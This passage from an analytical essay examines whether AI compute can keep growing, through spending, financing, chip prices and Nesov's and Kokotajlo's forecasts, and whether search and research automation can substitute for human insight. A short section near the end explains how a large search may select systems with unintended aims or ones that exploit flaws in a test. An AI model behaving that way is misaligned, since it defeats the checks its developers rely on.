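The cost of training a frontier model has been rising 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI, and the computing performance that a dollar buys has risen 49 percent a year since 2023. Multiplying 3.5 by 1.49 gives 5.2, close to the measured fivefold growth in training compute. Part of the rise in cost comes from longer runs, because a run that lasts 1.4 times as long costs 1.4 times as much on the same chips. Separating this out gives

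5.2 ≈ 2.5 (spending per month of training) × 1.4 (length of run) × 1.49 (performance per dollar)

On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for a little over half of the growth in compute, cheaper computation for about a quarter, and longer runs for a fifth. The split is approximate because the three trends cover different periods. Runs will probably stop getting longer around 2027. After that, growth can come only from higher spending and cheaper computation.

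Computation gets cheaper in spurts. Performance per dollar barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Customers don't always benefit from these gains. Rental prices for AI chips rose about 30 percent in early 2026 because demand grew faster than supply. Memory has grown from 52 to 63 percent of the component cost of AI chips since early 2024, so the memory shortage is making further price cuts harder.

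A gain of 49 percent a year is 0.17 orders of magnitude. If spending stayed fixed, a trillionfold increase in compute would take

12 / 0.17 ≈ 70 years

Higher spending can't shorten this time by much. AI investment is already almost 1 percent of world output, so even spending all of world output on AI would add only two of the twelve orders of magnitude. Cheaper chips would take almost 60 years to supply the other ten.

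Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume prices can keep falling for that long. Running a one-gigawatt site at full power for a year takes about $0.6 billion of electricity at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour. Everything else costs about $8 billion a year if the site lasts five years. If the chips and buildings were free and the chips were as efficient as conventional designs allow, about 200 times better than an H100, the electricity bill would still limit the total fall in price to about 3,000-fold. Going further would require much cheaper electricity or a different kind of computer.

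### How long spending can keep growing

Investment in AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in May 2026, according to Epoch AI, and the largest cloud companies had been increasing their capital expenditure by about 70 percent a year. Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and servers. The IEA notes that the capex of five technology companies now exceeds global investment in oil and gas production.

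The table shows the first year in which AI investment would pass a given share of world output. It starts from 1 percent in 2026 and assumes that the world economy grows 3 percent a year, ignoring inflation. The first column of dates continues the 70 percent trend. The second assumes that spending grows 2.7-fold a year, as it would have to for the world's AI compute to quadruple every year (4 / 1.49 ≈ 2.7).

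| Share of world output | Spending grows 1.7-fold a year | Spending grows 2.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 2031 | 2029 |
| 25 percent | 2033 | 2030 |
| 100 percent | 2036 | 2031 |

Total world investment, including houses, roads and factories, is about a quarter of the world's economic output. On the current trend, spending on AI therefore has to slow by about 2033, and probably a few years earlier, unless AI makes the whole economy grow much faster.

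The faster rate matters because of how the leading laboratories have grown. At the end of 2025, the five developers that Epoch AI tracks used about 38 percent of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents in operation. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute, but about half of that served its cloud business, and Google DeepMind shared the rest with services such as recommendation systems. Smaller developers, open-weight models and AI for images and biology used much of the remaining compute.

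If these five developers took over every other user's chips, they would have only 2.6 times as much compute. If they kept quadrupling their compute each year while the world's supply tripled, they would be using the whole supply by spring 2029. After that, they could keep quadrupling only if total spending grew at the faster rate in the table.

Compute would keep growing even if spending levelled off. Suppose the world's stock of AI chips has just grown 2.5-fold in a year, so that 60 percent of it is new. If companies then spent the same amount every year and prices kept falling, the stock would grow 1.9-fold in the first year, 1.7-fold in the second and 1.6-fold in the third, before subtracting retired chips. Growth would approach 1.49-fold a year, the rate at which computation gets cheaper.

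### What companies are spending

The largest technology companies' capital expenditure exceeded $400 billion in 2025. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reported that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier, and expected to spend $720 to $740 billion for the full year. Not all of this spending is for AI.

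The companies had not given totals for 2027 by the end of October, but Amazon said it would spend "meaningfully more" and Google expected a significant increase. Fitzgerald, a blogger who has tracked these figures for years, thinks $1 trillion is likely. That would be only about 37 percent more than in 2026. If the four companies' spending grew by 70 percent, in line with the trend, it would exceed $1.2 trillion.

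The companies are running short of spare cash. Over the year to September, their combined free cash flow, the cash left after operating costs and capex, fell from $209 billion to $62 billion. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. Google has also committed to $924 billion of future purchases. It spends about 65 percent of its technical investment on servers and networking equipment with useful lives of around six years, so it needs to earn that money back fairly quickly.

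After these results, shares in Alphabet, Google's parent, fell almost 13 percent in a day, a loss of about $500 billion, and Amazon's fell about 7 percent, according to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026). Microsoft's shares rose about 4 percent. Investors were reacting to more than the spending, since both Alphabet and Amazon had missed profit forecasts and Google's search business was slowing. Microsoft had cut its 2026 capex forecast by $5 billion, but because suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

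OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their compute. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on it in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic's compute spending is growing faster, at fourfold a year. It spent $433 million in all of 2023, then about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $6 billion in the second and nearly $10 billion in the third. Research and inference compute made up about 70 percent of Anthropic's $9.7 billion of expenses in 2025, according to figures collected by Epoch AI.

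### Borrowing against future revenue

The IEA concludes that data centre investment has outgrown what companies can fund from their own balance sheets, so the pace of construction now depends on lenders and shareholders. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines nearly $50 billion of debt behind the expansion Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year.

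Most of the money pays for Google's TPU chips. A company created for the purpose is borrowing $34.5 billion to buy more than a gigawatt's worth and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments go to the lenders. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom, which supplies the chips, has to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt. Lenders charge 5.75 percent interest on the largest guaranteed portion. They charge 8.5 percent on the $4.5 billion without a guarantee, partly because that debt is also repaid last. Another $15.2 billion pays for five data centres, and Google is giving similar guarantees on the rent.

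Epoch AI argues that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute, because lenders agreed to much of the financing before Anthropic's revenue took off. That seems right for the next year or two. But most of the lenders relied on guarantees from suppliers that profit from the same boom. A collapse in demand for AI would hurt Broadcom and Google just as their guarantees fell due. The partners hope to finance more than 20 gigawatts by 2028, which would take close to $700 billion at the price of the first deal. If Broadcom guaranteed the same share as in that deal, it would be responsible for almost $600 billion.

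Anthropic's suppliers also invest in it. In April 2026, Anthropic committed more than $100 billion over ten years for up to 5 gigawatts of Amazon's computing capacity, and Amazon agreed to invest $5 billion in Anthropic, with an option for up to $20 billion more, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* puts Anthropic's recent deals at about eight times its annual revenue as of July.

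Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November 2026 tested whether ordinary shareholders would also pay. The company first offered shares at $70 to $78, which valued it at about $1.3 trillion. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic's lower-than-expected IPO valuation might not top SpaceX*, reported that this was less than experts had expected earlier in the year. Strong demand let the company charge $83. It sold 980 million shares and raised about $81 billion, the most ever raised in a listing. The shares closed their first day at $97.17, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

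Investors have struggled to agree on what the company is worth. *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (Terrats, 2026) describes how the shares fell below the offer price within a week. Fortune reported that by 4 December they stood about 45 percent above it. The listing shows that stock markets will provide a very large sum despite fears of a bubble. But the largest listing in history would pay for only about two gigawatts of data centres, and $81 billion would cover Anthropic's compute bill for about a year if the bill keeps quadrupling.

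### Lead times and investors' patience

Epoch AI has argued that investment in compute will slow because projects take longer as they get bigger. A developer can rent a few thousand chips almost at once, but buying tens of thousands takes about half a year. Investments of $10 to $30 billion require very large data centres and power plants, which take two or three years to build. At around $300 billion, the industry needs new chip plants, which take four or five years. Each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year between planning a project and deploying the model.

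This matters because investors don't know what the returns will be. Epoch AI expects them to increase spending about tenfold, see what the new models earn, and then decide whether to continue. Longer projects delay each decision. When Epoch AI made the argument, OpenAI had a little over $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year. On that trend, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but Epoch AI allowed for longer lead times and put it at around 2035.

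Investors also have to believe in more growth when a project takes longer to build. OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning about $105 billion a year in August 2026. If their revenue tripled every year, a data centre that took two years to build would open when they were earning about $945 billion a year, and a chip plant that took four and a half years would open when they were earning almost $15 trillion. An investor in the chip plant has to commit money expecting them to reach that $15 trillion, or at least a large fraction of it.

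So far, spending has not slowed as the argument predicts. OpenAI's compute spending was growing 2.2-fold a year in mid-2025 and has since sped up to threefold. Lenders financed Anthropic's data centres before construction began, without waiting to see returns. Epoch AI acknowledged that lead times might shrink, as when xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, and that better forecasts of AI's economic value might let investors commit earlier. Rapid revenue growth seems to have had that effect. A stronger test of the argument will come when the industry needs many new chip plants, which take longer to build than data centres and whose owners have been through several busts.

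### Nesov's slowdown after 2028

In *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), Vladimir Nesov bases a similar forecast on the price of a single training system. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 24,000 chips in 2022. The system planned for Abilene, Texas, in 2026 would be about 160 times as powerful, or 3.55-fold growth a year. Nesov estimated that the leading system cost $4 to $5 billion in 2024 and would cost $22 to $28 billion in 2026. If the cost kept growing at that rate, it would reach $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov considered barely plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which probably couldn't happen without a transformative commercial success.

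If spending on the largest system then stopped growing, its computing power would grow only as computation got cheaper, by about 1.4-fold a year. Training systems would become about 2,000 times as powerful between 2022 and 2028, but the next 2,000-fold increase would take another 22 years, until about 2050. At Epoch AI's newer figure of 1.49-fold a year, it would take 19 years. A commenter objected that chip prices could fall as Nvidia's profit margins shrank. Nesov replied that removing those margins would cut the cost of a system by at most about 60 percent, which would save less than three years.

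Nesov also expected developers to run short of text at about the same time. Many current models are sparse, using only part of their network for each token, and these need more training data than the Chinchilla rule suggests. The largest run of 2028 might need 1,400 trillion tokens, almost three times the text on the indexed web. Nesov was also unsure whether reinforcement learning could produce new abilities or only draw out what a model learned in pretraining. There is now less reason for this doubt, because reasoning models have gone far beyond competition mathematics and coding, where reinforcement learning first worked.

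Nesov's forecast for 2026 was about right. Colossus 2, the largest data centre now operating, is somewhat more powerful than the system Nesov described. The forecast for 2028 looks too high. It implies about 15 million H100-equivalents, but Meta's Hyperion will have 3.7 million that January. Developers could make up the difference by training across several sites. Otherwise the largest systems will fall behind Nesov's trend before money runs out.

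### Could AI pay for itself?

The main reply to both arguments is that AI could earn enough to pay for much larger systems. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue was running at $30 billion a year at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. The total is slightly inflated, because Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud companies while OpenAI counts only its own share. If revenue kept tripling every year, it would match the size of today's world economy in about six years. The paper uses this extrapolation to show that either growth slows within six years or AI transforms the economy, and does not present it as a reasonable forecast.

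Workers receive about half of world output, or more than $50 trillion a year. If AI did a tenth of that work at half the current price, it would earn more than $2.5 trillion a year, enough to build about 65 one-gigawatt data centres annually. But competition between developers could push prices far lower, and most of the benefit would then go to their customers.

Fewer than six years of growth could undermine Nesov's forecast. You and Bye describe how growth slows as an industry matures, from tripling each year to doubling, then to 50 percent and then 20 to 30 percent. If the two companies' combined revenue triples once more and then slows in this way, it will reach about $1.2 trillion a year by August 2030. They could then plausibly finance a $770 billion system that lasts several years. If the slowdown has already begun, so that revenue only doubles in the next year, they will be earning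 about $490 billion a year in 2030, and a system of that size looks unaffordable. Their ability to finance it therefore depends heavily on whether their combined revenue passes $300 billion a year by August 2027.

Revenue growth already shows some signs of slowing. Combined revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026 but took about four months to double again, though You and Bye caution that the dates and figures are too uncertain to take literally. Revenue has also been growing faster than the companies' compute, which can't continue indefinitely unless they earn more per chip. OpenAI divided its chips about evenly between research and customers in 2025, so moving all of them to customers would only double what it could sell. Better software helps more. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew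 2.6-fold.

Revenue can grow for years as more people adopt existing products, even if the models stop improving, but eventually there are no new customers left to add. Paying for systems of the size Nesov doubted would probably require each new generation of models to do work that earlier ones couldn't, as coding agents did in late 2025.

Lenders' terms will provide earlier evidence than revenue. If lenders start financing chips for OpenAI and Anthropic without guarantees, at rates close to 5.75 percent, they expect the revenue to last. If they demand more guarantees, or if Broadcom and Google won't give them, growth could slow even while revenue is rising. Chip plants require the longest commitment, because a plant needs funding in 2026 or 2027 to supply chips in 2031. TSMC and the memory makers therefore have to estimate AI revenue in 2031 before anyone knows whether it will triple again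 in 2027.

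## Whether computing power can replace human insight

Developers are unlikely to get vast compute for decades, so it matters how much compute premise 2 requires. In the search version of the argument, brute force takes the place of understanding. How far it can do so depends on how much insight people still have to supply, whether to set up the search or to make it feasible with the compute available.

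### The Bitter Lesson

The best-known case for relying on compute is *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that make use of computation are ultimately the most effective, "by a large margin". Researchers who treat the available compute as fixed can improve a system mainly by building in human knowledge, such as rules for judging a chess position. This helps at first, but computation keeps getting cheaper, and a method that can use more of it soon overtakes the one built on human knowledge. Sutton saw this pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

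Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" supports replacing human knowledge of a subject with compute, but it doesn't show that compute can replace human insight into how to learn. The essay is sometimes read as saying that compute is all anyone needs, but Sutton singles out search and learning as the methods that keep improving with more compute, which means that many other methods don't. He advises researchers to stop building in the contents of minds, such as ideas about space or objects, and to build only the methods that can discover those contents. Someone still has to invent those methods. The essay also doesn't estimate how much compute any particular ability would take.

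### A trillion times more compute

In 2021 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo proposed a thought experiment about amounts. A "Compute Fairy" makes all computers a trillion times faster in 2016, with memory and bandwidth to match. Researchers have only the ideas they really had by 2020, but their largest projects can use 10³⁵ FLOP instead of 10²³. Kokotajlo imagined five things they might build:

- OmegaStar is a giant version of AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the strategy game StarCraft II. Its network is ten million times larger, about the size of a human brain. It trains on 30,000 different games, and also learns to predict text and video.
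- Amp(GPT-7) starts with a language model that has 10¹⁷ parameters, more than half a million times as many as GPT-3. Copies of the model split up tasks, call one another and combine the answers. An evolutionary search then runs 50,000 of these "bureaucracies", copies the best ones with changes, and repeats this for 50,000 generations.
- Crystal Nights repeats evolution in a virtual world the size of a planet, starting from primitive creatures.
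- Skunkworks designs machines. It spends a million times more compute on engineering simulations, which makes them much more detailed, and tests 1,000 variants of each design over 1,000 generations. NASA had already flown antennas that a much smaller search of this kind designed, and they worked better than the contractor's.
- Neuromorph simulates a scanned human brain and fills in whatever the scan missed at random. It runs 100,000 brains for a simulated year each, adjusts the rules and repeats this 100,000 times.

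Kokotajlo then asked how likely it was that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, would appear by the end of 2020 in this scenario. The answer is also an estimate of the chance that 10³⁵ FLOP is enough to train such a system with 2020's methods. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) had put the median requirement at roughly that level, which implies a 50 percent chance. Kokotajlo put the chance at 90 percent, and he estimated that even 80 percent would move Cotra's median date from around 2050 to around 2040.

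After hearing objections, Kokotajlo lowered his answer to 80 percent. The scaling laws might break, as they perhaps did for LSTMs, an older type of language network. Transformative work might also require practice on very long tasks, where a model has to act for months before it learns whether it did well. He gave this about 10 percent. He left another 5 percent for surprises, including a shortage of data. He also considered whether people tend to underestimate difficulty, but thought biases in the other direction were probably stronger.

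One reviewer objected that the five descriptions list what goes into each project but not what comes out. Researchers could have run a small version of the Amp(GPT-7) search on GPT-3's budget, and nobody knew whether 50,000 generations would be too few or far more than necessary. This is a serious gap. The search's compute budget is also flawed because it counts each call to the model as a single token. If a call took 1,000 tokens, the search would need about 500 times the entire 10³⁵ FLOP.

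One objection to Neuromorph is that if the method were promising, someone should already have produced a convincing simulated worm. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and a commenter calculated that a similar search for a working worm brain would cost about $3. Kokotajlo replied that worms may be harder to simulate per neuron, because their genes specify each neuron individually. He still considered Neuromorph the least likely of the five to succeed.

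### The evolution anchor

Evolution offers a way to estimate how much computation a search would need if it used almost no insight. The estimate, called the evolution anchor, is the total computation in all animal brains from the first neurons to modern humans.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, published the estimate that Bostrom later used in *Superintelligence*. They estimated 10²⁵ neurons by assuming 10¹⁹ insects with 10⁵ neurons each, as many as a fruit fly has, and multiplying by ten to include all other animals. The low end of their range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP per second seems to be a mistake. Even the least demanding neuron model they considered takes about 1 FLOP per second, so running 10²⁵ neurons a billion times faster than nature would take 10³⁴ FLOP per second, or about 3 × 10⁴¹ FLOP over a year.

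Cotra reached almost the same total by a different route. She assumed that a typical ancestor was about as simple as a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs perhaps 10,000 FLOP per second, and that about 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time. Nervous systems appeared about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds. The total is

10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP per second × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ FLOP

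Cotra saw about a 10 percent chance that training transformative AI with 2020's methods would take more computation than this. Evolution was an inefficient search, because populations were as large as their habitats allowed and animals often lived or died for reasons unrelated to intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom add that much of evolution's selection was for things like immune systems. They thought a well-designed search might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or even 25 orders of magnitude. With a reduction of 25, a single H100 could do the work in about half a minute, so this range is too wide to tell us much about how much computation the search would need in practice.

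### Why repeating evolution could cost more

The anchor counts only the computation done by brains. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objected that the simulated animals also need an environment, which evolution didn't have to simulate. The extra compute depends on how realistic the environment has to be. One commenter suggested a graphics card for each of 10 billion human-sized creatures, which would raise Cotra's estimate by only about half. Simulating every molecule on Earth might take 10⁶⁰ FLOP. Shulman and Bostrom expected an artificial environment designed to reward reasoning to work better than a copy of nature. That seems likely, but designing it would require some human insight into what makes intelligence evolve.

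Another objection is that Earth may have been lucky. Suppose evolution produces human-level intelligence on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. Anyone able to ask how hard it was would still live on a planet where it had evolved, so our existence doesn't show that it was easy. The anchor would then measure how long one very lucky search took. Shulman and Bostrom found that the strength of this objection depends on unsettled questions about how to reason from one's own existence. Under some common assumptions, the evolutionary record is compatible with intelligence being exceedingly hard to evolve, although it rules out many specific ways that could be true.

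Evolution also has to happen in order, because animals must live before selection can act on them. Fitting a billion years into one year leaves a billionth of a second for each simulated second, and an H100's clock ticks only about twice in that time. Adding chips lets more animals live at once but doesn't make any of their lives run faster. A faithful rerun within a year is therefore impossible on anything like current chips, however many there are. Cotra noted a milder version of the problem, that a model practising very long tasks would have to run at thousands of steps per second or training would take too long. Kokotajlo's fairy avoids the problem by making every computer faster, but most real growth in compute comes from doing more work in parallel.

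### Looking back from 2026

Since GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train, developers have gained only a few of the twelve orders of magnitude. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, Grok 4's, used about 1,600 times as much compute as GPT-3's. Some outsiders think the largest runs of 2026 passed 10²⁷ FLOP, but many leading models used less. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) quotes an Anthropic statement that most of the company's frontier models used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including reinforcement learning. A reply points out that the largest ones could still have used more.

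The table compares these runs with Cotra's 2020 estimates for transformative AI.

| Training run or estimate | FLOP | Orders of magnitude above GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Most Claude models released in 2026 | At most 10²⁶ | At most 2.5 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 3.2 |
| Largest run of 2026, outside guess | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 3.6 |
| Cotra, based on a human lifetime of learning | 10²⁸ | 4.5 |
| Cotra, brain-sized network, short tasks | 10³¹ | 7.5 |
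| Cotra's overall median, and Kokotajlo's budget | 10³⁵ | 11.5 |
| Cotra, brain-sized network, tasks of about a year | 10³⁸ | 14.5 |
| Cotra, evolution anchor | 10⁴¹ | 17.5 |

GPT-3 could write plausible paragraphs and short pieces of code. Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code, and OpenAI's automated "research intern" carries out tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. The models that do this work probably used about a hundred-millionth of Kokotajlo's compute budget, or less, so the progress since GPT-3 did not require vast compute.

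Transformative AI in Cotra's sense hasn't arrived, so her estimates could still prove right. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the organisation expects of an employee. The abilities that models lack might need far more compute than those they have. But models have progressed so much with less than four orders of magnitude more compute that it would be surprising if the remaining abilities took eight more.

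Cotra's forecast was wrong mainly about software. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that she came close on spending and chip prices but expected algorithms to improve by about 30 percent a year, when they have improved by about 200 percent a year. At that rate, algorithms triple in efficiency each year and improve about 700-fold in six years. Combined with the growth in physical compute, this makes today's largest training runs equivalent to one to three million times GPT-3's, or slightly more than six orders of magnitude. Measured in orders of magnitude, developers are about halfway to Kokotajlo's budget, and roughly half of that progress came from better methods.

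### How much people contributed

Much of the progress credited to compute therefore came from people, who invented the methods and wrote the training text. Evolution had to start from worms, while a language model starts from trillions of words in which people have recorded what they know. This probably explains much of the difference between 10²⁷ FLOP for a language model and 10⁴¹ FLOP for evolution.

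The contribution of better methods is hard to separate from that of more compute. Earlier research had estimated that better algorithms made language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out where this gain came from, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with and without particular improvements and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the tested improvements reduced it by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 obtained by multiplying the separate gains.

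They then trained models of several sizes and found that one change mattered more as compute grew. This was the switch from LSTMs to the Transformer, the network design behind almost all current language models. To match a weak Transformer, an LSTM needed about 8 times the compute. To match a stronger one, it needed 29 times. This is what happens when two methods follow scaling laws with different exponents. If the reducible part of the loss falls as C^(−a) for the old method and as C^(−b) for the new one, with b larger than a, the factor by which the new method cuts compute grows in proportion to

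C^(1 − a/b)

where C is the compute the old method uses. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the gap to the budgets of 2023 and got a saving of 352-fold. Choosing a better balance between model size and training data, as the Chinchilla rule does, contributed another 3.7-fold, and this gain also grows with scale. All the other improvements came to about 2.6-fold. The product is about 3,360, and on a logarithmic scale the two scale-dependent changes account for 88 percent of it.

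More compute could have substituted for the Transformer, but the amount needed kept rising. Someone who had stuck with LSTMs would have needed hundreds of times more compute to match a Transformer in 2023, and the multiple would be larger today. The Transformer would also have helped much less without the growth in compute. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, all the algorithmic progress since 2012 might amount to only a 20-fold gain in efficiency.

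The same result casts doubt on the estimate of six orders of magnitude. Transformers appear to become about 63 percent more efficient every year when compared with an LSTM, but only because developers train larger ones, and they don't improve at all when compared with an earlier Transformer of the same kind. Researchers in 2020 already had the Transformer, so some of the threefold annual progress may not be an improvement on their methods.

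These numbers are uncertain because the Transformers in the experiments had at most 29 million parameters, and the extrapolation covers several orders of magnitude. Few researchers have tried to make LSTMs scale well, so better tuning might narrow the gap. The analysis also stops in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning and reasoning models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the main finding but suggests another explanation. Researchers may have developed methods that work well at large scale because they expected compute to grow. If chips had been scarce, they might have found more methods that work at small scale.

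Researchers also need compute to recognise a good idea. A laboratory that tests a method only in small runs may discard it if its advantage appears only in large ones. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic quoted by Transformer, says experiments are essential before a long training run because developers want to be sure their algorithms are right before they spend the money.

### Search over programs

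Automated search has become practical by starting from human knowledge. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, searches over computer programs. An engineer supplies a program that already works, marks the parts the system may change and writes an evaluator, code that runs and scores each new version. Google's Gemini models take in some of the earlier versions with their scores and suggest edits. AlphaEvolve tests the edited programs, keeps promising ones and draws on them in later rounds. Random edits would break most programs, but Gemini has learned from human code which changes are likely to make sense, so the search needs far fewer attempts than blind evolution would.

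AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best method based on Volker Strassen's 1969 work. It also found a scheduling rule that recovers about 0.7 percent of Google's computing resources worldwide. Another of its programs sped up part of Gemini's own training, which shortened the total training time by about 1 percent. This is a small example of the improvement loop, with people choosing the problem and writing the test.

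Good tests are easiest to write where success is easy to define. Researchers can check a matrix method with algebra and test a scheduling rule on records of past workloads. There is no comparable test of whether a research direction is worth years of work. Testing new training methods is also expensive, since each test requires a training run. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a search that saves money by using only small runs could miss the next Transformer. Search can already replace much of the human ingenuity needed to reach a goal that people have expressed as a score, but there is much less evidence that it can choose the goal or the score.

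### Why reliance on search worries safety researchers

An engineer who designs a system usually knows why each part is there and can predict some of the ways it might fail. A search returns a system that passed a test, but many different systems might pass the same test and behave differently in situations it didn't cover. Evolution is the standard example because, as Shulman and Bostrom point out, it produced human intelligence without aiming at it. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, yet many people now use contraception. A search for capable AI could likewise produce a system with aims that nobody intended.

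How serious this is depends on what the search produces. People can read AlphaEvolve's programs and, in some cases, prove that the result is correct. A neural network is much harder to inspect. Training one is also a search: an algorithm repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers to reduce a measured error, and nobody chooses what the individual numbers mean. Sutton's advice to stop designing the contents of minds has worked very well as engineering, but it also means that developers often can't explain what their systems have learned.

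More compute can make this worse. Suppose one candidate in a million gets a very high score by exploiting a flaw in the test. A search through a thousand candidates will probably not find one, while a search through a billion will find about a thousand. If these score higher than the candidates that do the task properly, the search will choose one of them. The people who wrote the test would then have to discover the flaw by examining the winner, which is hardest when the winner is a neural network.

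## Whether research automation needs more compute

According to premise 3, the improvement loop keeps accelerating once it is running. Suppose a laboratory has automated all its research but can't get any more chips. The AI researchers could propose ideas and write code far faster than people do, but they would still need compute to test them. If testing holds research back, progress will speed up for a while and then settle at a pace that depends on the number of chips. If the AI researchers can find ways around the shortage, a software-only intelligence explosion is possible, in which better algorithms keep speeding up progress on the same chips.

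### Labour, compute and the pace of research

Economists study limits of this kind with a production function, a formula that relates output to inputs. The version common in this debate is

Y = (a L^ρ + (1 − a) K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, L is research labour (human or AI), and K is experiment compute. All three equal 1 today, so Y = 3 means progress is three times as fast as it is now. The weight a is labour's share of research spending, assuming the laboratory spends its money efficiently.

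The elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ), is the percentage by which an efficient laboratory raises its ratio of compute to labour when labour becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to compute. Labour and compute are substitutes when the elasticity is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. When it equals 1, ρ = 0 and the formula becomes Y = L^a × K^(1 − a).

If ρ is negative, the labour term shrinks towards zero as L grows, and only the compute term is left. With a = 0.5 and K = 1, the pace can never exceed

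0.5^(1/ρ)

The limit is 0.5⁻⁵ = 32 when ρ = −0.2, and 0.5^(−2.5) ≈ 5.7 when ρ = −0.4. It is 2 when ρ = −1, as in Davidson's example of projects that spend half their time waiting for experiments.

The table gives the pace of progress for several amounts of labour. Davidson's automated workforce ranged from 120,000 to 14 million workers, about 12 to 1,400 times the staff of the leading laboratories. This workforce would use all the chips that trained the model, so the laboratory would need other chips for its experiments.

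| ρ | Elasticity | 12 times the labour | 1,400 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.5 | 37 | 316 | No limit |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 3.0 | 11 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.6 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

With 12 times the labour, progress is roughly two to three and a half times as fast in every row. The value of ρ makes a large difference only for larger workforces.

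The limits also depend on the weight a. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a 2024 estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. With a = 1/3, the limits fall from 32 to 7.6 and from 5.7 to 2.8. If compute has taken a larger share of research budgets since then, the limits are lower still.

### Epoch AI's case for a strong bottleneck

Epoch AI argued that if labour and compute are complements, better software can speed up progress only until compute runs short. Machine learning researchers often can't tell whether a method works until they run it, and new ideas tend to take more experiments to find as the field advances. Extra labour can improve the design of experiments, but once they are as efficient as researchers can make them, progress on a fixed stock of chips should slow down.

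Epoch AI acknowledged that nobody had a good estimate of the elasticity for AI research, so it used Oberfield and Raval's estimate of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing. Epoch AI thought an elasticity this low would end a software-only explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold.

Davidson quotes this argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note. He isn't sure where the tenfold figure comes from. In his reconstruction, an elasticity of 0.7 limits progress to about six times today's pace. Estimates of ρ for the wider economy run from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the limit between 2 and 100 times today's pace.

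### Davidson's case for a weak one

Davidson thinks manufacturing data are a poor guide to AI research. The ratio of labour to capital in those data varies by only about a factor of two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. The manufacturing estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, whereas automated researchers would become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. Forethought cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a laboratory were as good as its best one.

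Estimates of ρ tend to be closer to zero over longer periods. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that this is because firms eventually find production methods that suit the inputs they have. Factories may take decades to reorganise, but Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might adapt in days or weeks.

As an extreme case, he imagines so many AI researchers that they could do an experiment's arithmetic in their heads. This shows that labour can in principle replace compute, but the substitution doesn't help a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips. AI researchers run on chips too, and a language model uses vastly more compute to reason through a multiplication than a chip uses to perform it.

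Davidson also finds the limits hard to believe, because an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could run smaller experiments, abandon failing ones early, speed up every part of the software and come up with much better ideas. He considers a limit below ten times today's pace implausible, and one below 30 times somewhat implausible, so he puts ρ between −0.2 and 0. This intuition is reasonable, but because he chose ρ to fit it, the formula adds no independent evidence about where the limit is.

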